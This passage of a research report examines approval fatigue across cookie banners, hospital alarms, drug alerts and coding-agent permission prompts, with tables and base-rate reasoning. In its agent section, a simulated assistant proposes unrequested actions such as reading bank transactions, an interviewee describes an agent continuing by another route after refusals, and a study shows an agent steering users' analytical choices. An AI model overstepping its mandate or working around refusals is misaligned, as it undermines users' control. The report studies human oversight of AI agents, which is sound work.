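They think the rate of closing banners rose by about two percentage points a day because participants were losing interest in the study. Another of their analyses is slightly more consistent with fatigue. When they compared each person's earlier and later choices, closing rose by 2.3 points for every ten sites visited, and the number of days no longer made a clear difference. But participants chose how many sites to visit, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the randomised one.

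Neither result rules out an effect that builds up over years. Participants had seen cookie banners long before they joined the study, though fewer than Europeans see, so any early habituation would already have happened.

### Fatigue, design or indifference?

High acceptance rates could mean that the requests have worn people down, that manipulative design steers them, or that they don't mind cookies. Fatigue does not explain the American results well, because as people disengaged during the week, they closed more banners and accepted slightly fewer. But people can't always close a banner without making a choice. In a French experiment that required a choice to continue, 83% of participants accepted all cookies on a neutral banner.

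Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024) report that experiment in *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*. The 3,947 participants visited three mock shopping sites for what they thought was market research. Each person saw one of six banners on the first site and the same banner again on the second. On the third site, everyone saw the neutral one.

| Banner on the first two sites | Refused or personalised, first site | Refused or personalised, third site (neutral banner) |
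|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 17% | 19% |
| No "decline" button on the first screen | 4% | 10% |
| "Accept" highlighted | 18% | Little change |
| "Decline" highlighted | 34% | 30% |
| Traffic-light colours and icons | 38% | 27% |
| Buttons that mention being tracked | 47% | 36% |

The last column suggests people form habits quickly. Those who had twice seen a banner without a "decline" button then refused a neutral banner about half as often as those who had seen only neutral ones. Habituation would make everyone look less closely at the third banner, but it does not explain why some groups became more likely to accept and others more likely to refuse. A learned action could explain both changes, as could a wish to be consistent. The visits were only minutes apart, so the effect may fade. Half of the people who accepted said they had done so out of habit.

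Design strongly affects whether people who dislike tracking manage to refuse it. But most people also accept on neutral banners, so design cannot explain most acceptance. Many of them seem willing. In the French survey, 52% said they were comfortable sharing their data online even without knowing what it was for, and 31% were not comfortable sharing it in any way. In the American study, about 62% of choices were meant to accept cookies and 30% to reject them, counting a closed banner as whatever the person believed closing it meant. The two studies used different questions in different countries, but both suggest that about three in ten people object.

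Being willing to accept cookies is not quite the same as being indifferent to them. When the Americans explained why they had accepted cookies, 39% said they trusted the site, while 22% said accepting was easier. The second answer is closer to indifference, but someone who would have refused if refusing had been easy could also give it.

Someone who does not mind cookies may click "accept" out of habit, and the click will match her preference. But she would also click "accept" on a site where she did mind them.

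### Should websites stop asking?

In *Ban Cookie Banners*, the legal scholar Klonick (2025) argues that the law should abolish cookie banners. She says people cannot give informed consent through them because they have no time to learn what they are agreeing to. By one estimate, reading every privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take 244 hours. In an experiment, 98% of participants agreed to terms that required them to give up their first-born child. Banners also address an outdated technology, since advertisers can now recognise people by the characteristics of their devices. Her most serious objection is that banners block better laws, because governments and companies can point to them as proof that they have dealt with privacy.

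Klonick concedes that banners made tracking visible and that they hold every website to the same rule. She still rejects reforming them, because a better banner would depend on the same unrealistic idea of consent. She prefers limits on tracking itself, duties of loyalty for companies that hold personal data, protective default settings and privacy signals that a browser sends to every site.

One reply is that badly designed banners do not show that asking is useless. Many of the clicks that look mindless come from banners designed to get a "yes", and the French results show that other designs get very different answers. People were also more often satisfied with their choice when the buttons mentioned tracking than when the banner was neutral (64% compared with 54%). Bielova and colleagues add that the three privacy-friendly designs produced refusal rates of 34% to 47%, close to the 31%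 to 48% of people whose survey answers suggested they would want to refuse or personalise.

This reply is only partly convincing. Similar totals do not show that the people who refused were the ones who objected. A highlighted "decline" button may attract as many thoughtless clicks as a highlighted "accept" button, and "Accept to be tracked" is not neutral wording. The experiment shows that design affects people's answers, but it does not show which design gets answers that reflect what they want. Changing the buttons also does not address Klonick's point that people don't know what happens to their data afterwards.

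Her proposal for browser signals still requires people to answer, but only once instead of on every site. Farronato and colleagues estimate that a single browser setting would be worth $3.70 a week more to the average user than even the best banner with clear defaults, mostly because it saves time. A banner took 7.3 seconds on average in ordinary browsing, and that would have to fall to about 0.6 seconds for banners to do as well as the browser setting. The estimate assumes that the browser's question is free of manipulation and that everyone answers it, which may be too hopeful. Still, people seem to want the option. In the American survey, 62% preferred a tool that would answer for them, while 13% preferred to choose site by site.

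Differences between people were more than five times as large as differences between websites, so asking each person once would capture most of the information the banners collect. One setting would still lose some of it, because 31% of the Americans varied their choices between sites even when the banner was neutral.

### The EU's plan

The European Commission proposed something similar in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to data law. Heer (2026) explains in *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners* that websites would no longer need consent for simple statistical cookies, and people could decline tracking everywhere through a browser signal. Media companies would apparently have been free to ignore the signal. Google argued that lawmakers should delete the article on browser signals.

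*19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed that article on 18 June 2026, and that the groups want it restored. On 21 October, the Council settled its negotiating position, which calls for fewer banners but places no obligation on browsers. None of this is law yet. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, after which the two institutions and the Commission must negotiate a final text.

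### What a recorded "yes" is worth

The French figures give a rough idea of how much a system can learn from someone who clicks "accept". This estimate assumes that the 31% who were uncomfortable sharing data in any way would want to refuse and that the other 69% are willing, so the odds that a given person is willing are 69 to 31 before they click. On the neutral banner, only 17% refused or personalised, so at least 14 of every 100 people objected but accepted anyway. Clicking "accept" therefore raises the odds to at most 69 to 14, which is 2.2 times as high as before. On the banner without a "decline" button, at least 27 of the 31 objectors in every 100 people accepted, so clicking "accept" multiplies the odds by at most 1.15.

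An assistant that expected 95% of answers to be right would instead multiply the odds by 19, as in the overnight layover example.

A "no" on the banner without a "decline" button is much more informative, because people had to look for a way to decline, and some took up to 17 seconds. A "no" on a banner that highlights "decline" doesn't require that search and may be as thoughtless as the usual "yes". What a system can infer from an answer therefore depends on how easy the alternatives were, so developers should store with each answer which buttons the person saw, which one stood out and how many clicks each choice took.

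Suppose the travel assistant wants to send the traveller's passport details to a hotel, and shows her a large "Continue" button above a small link to "Options". If she presses "Continue", the assistant may formally have the permission it needs, but it has learned very little about whether she minds sharing them. It should not use the click to decide what to send to the next hotel. She may also have learned to press "Continue", and could do the same when the assistant asks to make a payment.

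## What do hospital alarms show about requests that rarely matter?

Someone who clicks through a cookie banner without reading it usually loses little. Ignoring a hospital alarm is usually harmless too, but occasionally a patient dies because nobody responded. Like hospital alarms, approval requests from AI agents include many trivial cases and a few serious ones.

### How the alarms work

A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen. It raises an alarm when a measurement stays outside set limits for a few seconds, when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm, or when there is a technical problem such as a loose electrode. Brushing one's teeth can trigger a false heart-rhythm alarm. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds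 in San Francisco for 31 days. Most of the 2.56 million alarms were silent text messages, but audible alarms still averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the recorded signals and found that 88.8% were false.

When a clinician prescribes a drug, software checks the order against the patient's allergies, other medicines and sometimes kidney function. If it finds a possible problem, it shows a drug-safety alert, and the clinician can change the order, cancel it or override the alert.

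Alarm fatigue is when people who receive many alarms, most of them inconsequential, respond to them more slowly or less often. Other definitions also name a cause, and Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) note in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* that the field has no agreed definition. The best-known case is a death that the American press reported in 2010. A patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

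### Why ignoring an alarm is usually right

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of real emergencies, also sounds in 10% of checks when nothing is wrong, and 1% of checks involve a real emergency. In 10,000 checks, there will be 100 emergencies, and the monitor will sound for 95 of them. It will also sound for 990 of the 9,900 harmless cases. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore

0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 95 / 1,085, or about 9%

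A nurse who ignores a single alarm will be right 91% of the time, but if she ignores all of them, she will miss 95 emergencies that the monitor detected.

A more sensitive monitor would hardly help. Even if it caught every emergency, only 9.2% of alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% instead would raise the share to 49%.

Checking may be worthwhile even if only 9% of alarms are real. If each check takes a minute, the nurse spends about 11 minutes for every real emergency she finds, which is well worth it to save a life. But 11 minutes would be a poor use of the traveller's time if her assistant were warning her about middle seats.

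An alarm can also be true but not matter. Drew and colleagues confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, but 93% of the episodes were too short to need treatment. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) describes a video study at a children's hospital in Philadelphia, where almost all 11,745 alarms were valid but only 50 were critical. An AI agent's request can likewise describe an action accurately but concern something the user doesn't care about.

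### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range, 46% to 96%, in 23 later and overlapping studies. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), clinicians overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

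Many of these overrides are sensible. Van der Sijs describes three studies in which patient harm followed between 2.3% and 6% of overridden alerts. Two of the studies judged whether the harm was preventable. In one, 0.8% of overrides led to preventable harm, and in the other, none did. Clinicians often know something that the software doesn't take into account. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (Isaac, Weissman and Davis, 2009), the odds that a clinician would accept an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had taken the drug before.

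But clinicians also override alerts they should follow. Poly and colleagues report that expert reviewers judged 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The variation within one study, by Nanji and colleagues, is more informative because the alerts came from the same outpatient clinics.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
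| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often, but reviewers judged nearly all of the allergy overrides appropriate and nearly all of the kidney overrides inappropriate. The clinicians may have stopped distinguishing between the two kinds of alert, or they may have disagreed with the reviewers' guidelines. Either way, the override rate alone could not have shown which overrides were appropriate. Similarly, a developer who knows only that users approve 78% of an agent's requests cannot tell whether they are approving the right ones.

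### Two ways to miss a real alarm

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons why a person might miss more real alarms. She may get worse at telling real alarms from false ones, or she may demand stronger evidence before she responds. The theory assumes that each alarm gives her an impression of how serious it is. Real alarms seem more serious on average, but some false alarms seem more serious than some real ones, so she has to set a threshold and respond to every alarm that seems serious enough to exceed it.

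If H is the share of real alarms she responds to, F is the share of false alarms she responds to, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means she is better at telling the two apart, and a higher c means she needs stronger evidence before she responds. The table shows an invented nurse who responds well at first, and two ways she might change.

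| | Real alarms answered | False alarms answered | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| Later, if she demands stronger evidence | 70% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Later, if she gets worse at telling them apart | 70% | 45% | 0.7 | −0.2 |

She misses 30% of real alarms in both of the later cases, so an observer also needs to know how she responds to false alarms to tell which change occurred. A nurse who can no longer tell the alarms apart needs clearer information, but one who has raised her threshold needs a reason to lower it, such as fewer false alarms.

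Raising the threshold can be rational. Someone who wants to keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible should respond only when the evidence favours "real" over "false" by more than

(1 − p) / p × (cost of a needless response / cost of a miss)

where p is the share of cases that are real. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the evidence needs to be better than 1 to 1 when half of the cases are real, and better than 99 to 1 when 1% are. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless response, the required ratio at 1% falls back to 1 to 1. People go wrong when they adjust to how rare the danger is and forget how bad it would be.

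### Rare targets

In visual search experiments, people miss far more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in simulated baggage scans. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies showing that rarity also affects trained radiologists and airport security officers. It gives the incidence of breast cancer in Australia as about 0.115%, far below the 1% in the baggage experiment.

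Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may get into a rhythm of answering "no" and press the button too soon, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes as a bias that operates in some circumstances. They may stop looking too early, or they may need more evidence before they accept an object as a target. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) favours this last explanation, at least when the display keeps changing. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their attention has drifted. All of these could contribute, and the main cause may vary by task.

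The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts had made them more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from harmless objects.

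An AI developer could try something similar by planting harmful proposals among an agent's approval requests. This might make users more willing to refuse, but they would probably refuse more harmless proposals too. The evidence from screening is also discouraging, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over screening the images twice.

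### Too many alerts, or the same one again?

The first section used Ancker and colleagues' study of primary care clinicians to compare causes of fatigue. The study also estimated the effect of extra alerts. It used records from a network of community health centres in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013. The 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them. Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for low acceptance, overload and habituation, which they called desensitisation.

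Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. If the rate started at 20%, it would be 14% with one more reminder per visit and about 10% with two more. The rate was a further 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. These repeats made up a median of 26% of each clinician's reminders and 32% of drug alerts.

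These figures compare different clinicians, so they do not prove that adding a reminder would cause the same fall. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which is hard to explain by overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect this is due to differences between patients, such as how many medicines they took. A randomised trial they cite provides stronger evidence that volume matters. Researchers sent public-health messages by email, fax or text, and each extra message per week cut the odds that recipients remembered a message's content by 41%.

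The repeats may have done badly because clinicians had already made up their minds. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time gave the same response to 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% for those who accepted it. For drug alerts, clinicians who overrode the first one overrode 99.9% of the repeats. Similarly, if the traveller has declined travel insurance, she will probably decline again when the assistant repeats the question.

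Ancker and colleagues could study desensitisation in only six new reminders, and only one, about flu vaccination, showed an early peak followed by a fall. Patients who come in late in the flu season have often had the vaccine elsewhere, which could explain the fall. But another study they cite found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

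Acceptance can also stay steady for years. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), clinicians received alerts when a patient's genes affected how the body processes certain painkillers. They accepted 60% of these alerts in both 2020 and 2024, with small changes in between. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken such painkillers before, and the study's totals imply that they accepted about 96% of the other alerts. This is an observational result for one kind of alert, but it suggests that clinicians keep responding to alerts that give them new information about the patient.

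### Is decision fatigue real?

Decision fatigue is the idea that each decision uses up some mental capacity, so later ones get worse. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026) traces it to the psychologist Roy Baumeister's theory that self-control draws on a limited resource. Psychologists call the exhaustion of that resource ego depletion. Two replication projects, published in 2016 and 2021, each had more than 20 laboratories test for ego depletion with a common procedure, and both found effects close to zero.

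The most famous evidence from real decisions comes from Israeli parole hearings, where Danziger and colleagues reported in 2011 that prisoners were much more likely to get parole early in the day or just after the judges had eaten. They took this to mean that tired judges fall back on the safe option of refusing. Critics replied that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers, who get parole less often, tended to come just before a break. According to Andersson and colleagues, most of the criticism was that the study had overestimated the effect. They also mention an unpublished replication that found a weaker effect, and later studies of judges with mixed results.

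Supporters can cite many other studies. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) covers 23 articles, 13 of them from healthcare. One article from outside healthcare analysed 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. Doctors also prescribe more antibiotics as their shifts go on, which researchers have attributed to tired doctors choosing the quicker option.

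Andersson and colleagues object that most of this research searched existing data for patterns without first committing to a prediction. Almost any pattern can then count as evidence of fatigue. For example, a tired nurse might spend less time on each call because she makes less effort, or more time because she thinks more slowly.

Nurses on the Swedish advice line gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight, but this rise may reflect sicker callers rather than tired nurses. When shifts overlapped, the tired nurses' ratings were only 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale than those of the rested nurses, and the uncertainty range just included zero. The researchers had designed the study to detect an effect half the size of one reported at an orthopaedic clinic, where the share of patients scheduled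 for surgery fell from about 40% to 20% over half a day. They found no effect that large, though a smaller one is still possible.

The idea that decisions in general get worse over a few hours therefore looks doubtful, but tiredness may still slow people down. In the Philadelphia video study, nurses took longer to respond to alarms towards the end of the workday, although the study did not assign nurses to alarms at random.

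### Do people respond better to fewer alerts?

Removing alerts that everybody overrides can make responses look better even if nobody changes their behaviour. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts, so the acceptance rate doubled from 7% to 14%. But suppose the pharmacists accepted 7 out of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they never accepted. They would then accept 7 out of 50, or 14%, without reading any alert more carefully. To show that responses have improved, researchers need to compare responses to the same alerts before and after the removal, or measure what happens to patients.

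In a Dutch trial, nine intensive-care units switched, in random order, to a system that showed only alerts about high-risk drug combinations. Among 9,887 patients, staff gave about 12% fewer of these combinations after the switch. The review *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* (2024) adds that staff monitored more of the remaining combinations properly and that patients spent less time in intensive care. However, only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so some of the benefit may have come from introducing good alerts rather than from removing bad ones.

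Efforts to reduce monitor alarms have had less success. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (2016) describes an intensive-care unit that switched off ten kinds of alarm or tone and adjusted others, but did not solve alarm fatigue. In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (2025), average response times rose in two units after a programme to reduce alarm fatigue, from 1.8 to 2.3 seconds in one and from 3.2 to 4.7 seconds in the other. These are small before-and-after comparisons, and nurses who already respond within a few seconds have little room to improve.

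Hospitals can also grade alerts by severity, so that staff know which to answer first. In one study that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, clinicians overrode 27% of serious overdose alerts and 53% of minor ones. The gap was smaller for drug interactions, where they overrode 85% of serious alerts and 93% of minor ones. In another study, clinicians overrode the lowest-grade interaction alerts slightly less often than the highest-grade ones. Severity labels apparently help only if clinicians agree that they mark the cases that matter.

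Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, found that staff in three Swedish emergency departments took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a severe monitor alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a less severe one. An extra 50 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of about ten seconds for less severe alarms but less than half a second for severe ones. Part of the gap exists because less severe alarms stop by themselves if the patient recovers, so staff have less reason to hurry. Still, the results suggest that people who hear many alarms can keep responding quickly to the most serious ones if they can tell which those are.

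### From alarms to an assistant's questions

An approval request is a lot like a drug alert, because the quickest way to dismiss either is to let the action go ahead. The base-rate calculation and the research on rare targets both apply when harmful proposals are rare. A dangerous command among hundreds of routine ones is easy to miss, even for someone who would recognise it on its own.

A clarifying question differs from an alert because it asks for something only the person knows. When a clinician overrides an alert, reviewers can check the patient's chart to judge whether she was right, and in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, they usually agreed with one another. No record shows whether the traveller would rather arrive the night before her conference, so a developer has no correct answer to compare her replies with and can't calculate d′ or c for them.

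The closest equivalent of a false alarm is a question whose answer the assistant could have guessed. If it would guess correctly 91% of the time, only 9% of truthful answers will change what it does, the same share as the real alarms in the example. But an unanswered question is less dangerous than an unanswered alarm if the assistant has a safe default. A patient whose heart has stopped cannot wait, but an assistant that doesn't know when the traveller wants to arrive can hold a refundable fare and ask later.

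A careless reply to an assistant's question may do more lasting harm than an ignored alarm. After a nurse silences an alarm, the monitor keeps measuring the patient and can sound again. But if a traveller carelessly answers that they prefer to arrive the night before, the assistant may record that preference, stop asking, and book every later trip that way.

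## What happens when AI agents ask permission for every action?

A coding agent works in short steps. It reads code, changes a file, runs a command, looks at the result and decides what to do next. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it changes a file or runs a command. It doesn't ask before actions that can't change anything, such as opening a file or searching for a word (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, March 2026).

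Suppose a developer at the traveller's airline asks the agent to fix a bug that puts the wrong date on return tickets. The agent reads the code, then asks to edit a file and to run the tests. Two tests fail, so it asks to edit another file and to run them again. After ten rounds, the developer has answered 20 requests about one bug. He couldn't have answered them in advance, because the agent chose each step after seeing the result of the last. The more work the agent does, the more requests he gets, though he may care about only one or two of the decisions.

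Anthropic estimates in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that developers face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said that reviewing them defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

### What approval rates can show

Users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March account, and 97% according to its August account. The company thinks a rate that high means many people approve by reflex. It also accepts that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. By the same base-rate argument that applies to hospital alarms, safe commands alone could produce an approval rate that high.

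The rise between March and August is also hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure. The agent may have made fewer bad proposals by August, and users who disliked the prompts could have switched to automated review by then, leaving a different group to answer them.

Users' settings are better evidence that people find the requests a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad. It doesn't make clear whether these percentages are of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of users with a very broad rule could be between about 24% and 48%. At some point, 62% of users had turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive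 sessions started with the prompts off.

People who turn prompts off may still be supervising the agent in another way. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have stopped checking each step in advance and started watching for trouble instead. (They may also give the agent longer tasks, which offer more occasions to interrupt.)

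*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the permission prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. Some reports fell into both groups. Because the reports cover only cases where damage occurred, they can't show how often automatic approval causes it.

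### One dangerous command per session

Testing whether people read permission prompts requires sending them one they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what it measured, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

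Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block each action, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic reports how many commands only one of the two caught, and the other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
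| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. A human check behind a classifier could still be useful, since someone who sees three prompts a day might read them far more carefully than these testers did.

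The testers also got worse as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This decline explains few of the failures, because testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. If they had kept refusing at 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands, 36 more than they did, and still approved the other 874.

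Whether we can attribute the fall to the earlier prompts depends on how the study timed the dangerous one. Anthropic says only that the swap came "partway through each session", not whether the moment was random. If it came after a fixed number of minutes, the testers who had answered 50 prompts by then would be the fastest clickers, who probably read less from the start. If the timing was random, the fall would be good evidence of elicitation fatigue, though it couldn't separate tiredness from habituation or from a reasonable belief that the prompts were harmless. Harder-to-recognise commands don't seem to explain the fall, because the classifier's block rate stayed the same however long the session had been.

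The 83% needs a different explanation. Testers who use coding agents at work may have already been in the habit of approving. Some may not have understood the command, even though Anthropic considered it clearly dangerous. Others may have understood it but not cared, because they had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment and were presumably there to finish a coding task. Unlike habit, indifference to a test machine wouldn't carry over to their jobs, so we can't infer from the study how often a developer would approve the same command on a computer that holds her own work.

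Anthropic sells the product and published the study to explain why it was making automated review the default. The comparison also leaves out mistaken refusals. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so the actual classifier's 89% means little without the share of harmless commands it would have blocked in the same sessions. Without the same figure for the testers, readers cannot tell whether they were bad at recognising danger or just very reluctant to refuse.

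### People who are looking for trouble

Players of a browser game caught dangerous commands far more often than Anthropic's testers did. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports more than 40,000 plays in which people approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Players knew that some commands were threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were. They missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86% of their dangerous commands. The two sets of commands differed, and people who choose to play a game about agent permissions probably know more than most. Still, many of the testers could probably have recognised a dangerous command if they had been looking for one.

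The players' vigilance led to false alarms. About 35% of them caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked one routine clean-up command 45% of the time. In signal detection terms, the warning seems to have lowered their threshold for refusing. Even so, 7% approved everything. Misses fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of a run, which could be due to fatigue or to players rushing to beat the clock.

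The study closest to the traveller's situation is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which eleven were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading the user's recent bank transactions. Each prompt described the action in ordinary language.

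People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested ones. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions automatically and asked people about the other ten, which included all seven unrequested actions. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. They did no better with fewer prompts, even though a much larger share of their prompts deserved a refusal.

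| Study | Share of requests that people should have refused | Share of those that people did refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Wauters, browser game | About 34% | About 66% |
| Yan, approval of all 18 actions | 39% | 59.6% |
| Yan, approval of 10 actions | 70% | 53.9% |

The first row fits research showing that people tend to miss rare targets. The last two rows suggest that making bad requests more common helps only up to a point. With only 18 actions, though, the first group may not have had time to tire of answering, in which case shorter questioning would have had no fatigue to reduce.

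People may also have wanted some of the actions they approved. Among those asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, an unrequested call that many travellers might welcome. They approved only 32% of the other six unrequested actions. Whether $12 insurance is overreach depends on the person, whereas a dangerous command is wrong for almost everyone.

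A third group in Yan's study first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked, and overall they blocked fewer of these actions than people with no rules. Yan added some participants to this group later without random assignment, but the result was similar in the original random sample. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

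Professionals report being more careful than Anthropic's testers were. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they check more closely when the request is to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If that were equally true of Anthropic's testers, more than 14% of them would probably have noticed. Either people overestimate how careful they are, or they are more careful at work than in somebody else's test environment. The survey has no behavioural data to show which.

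### Why plans get more refusals

Before starting a larger task, Claude Code can set out a plan and ask the user to approve it. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, and they have good reasons to. The developer may see one plan for every 20 commands, so reading plans takes little of his day. A mistake in the plan would affect all the work that follows. The plan is also written in ordinary language about things he knows. He can tell at a glance that the agent intends to fix the date on the ticket when the real error is in the booking, but he may not know whether a particular command is necessary.

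However, the difference in refusals doesn't measure the difference in how carefully people review plans and commands. Plans probably deserve rejection more often than commands, because the agent writes them before it knows much about what the user wants. Rejecting a plan may also mean "do it another way", as when the traveller turns down an itinerary because she wants to stay nearer the conference. People who ask for a plan have also chosen to review one.

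Answers about plans can carry much more information than answers about commands. By the formula for H(e) earlier in the report, a yes-or-no answer about a command, which is "yes" 97% of the time, can carry at most 0.19 bits, while one about a plan, which is "yes" 61% of the time, can carry up to 0.96. One answer about a plan could therefore carry as much information as about five answers about commands, or more if people answer the commands by reflex.

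Rejecting a plan is also clearer than refusing a single action, because it rules out the whole approach. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests while debugging, and the agent continued by another route. He could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had tried to set. The researchers recommend that tools let people distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach.

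Approving a plan can't replace all later checks, because the agent may discover something nobody planned for. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, by which point one early mistake could have spoiled everything after it.

People may also read a proposal closely and still adopt the agent's view of it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 practitioners of causal analysis a dataset and an AI coding agent to help them reach a policy recommendation. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The practitioners did not know this, and they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant no influence. More than half considered the final recommendation more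 their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

Following the agent was not an error, since both options were defensible, but it does affect what a system can learn from the answers. If a developer would have approved plan B just as readily had the agent favoured it, his approval of plan A shows that he finds it acceptable, not that he prefers it. Deferring in this way is not carelessness in the usual sense, and sending him fewer requests would not obviously change it.

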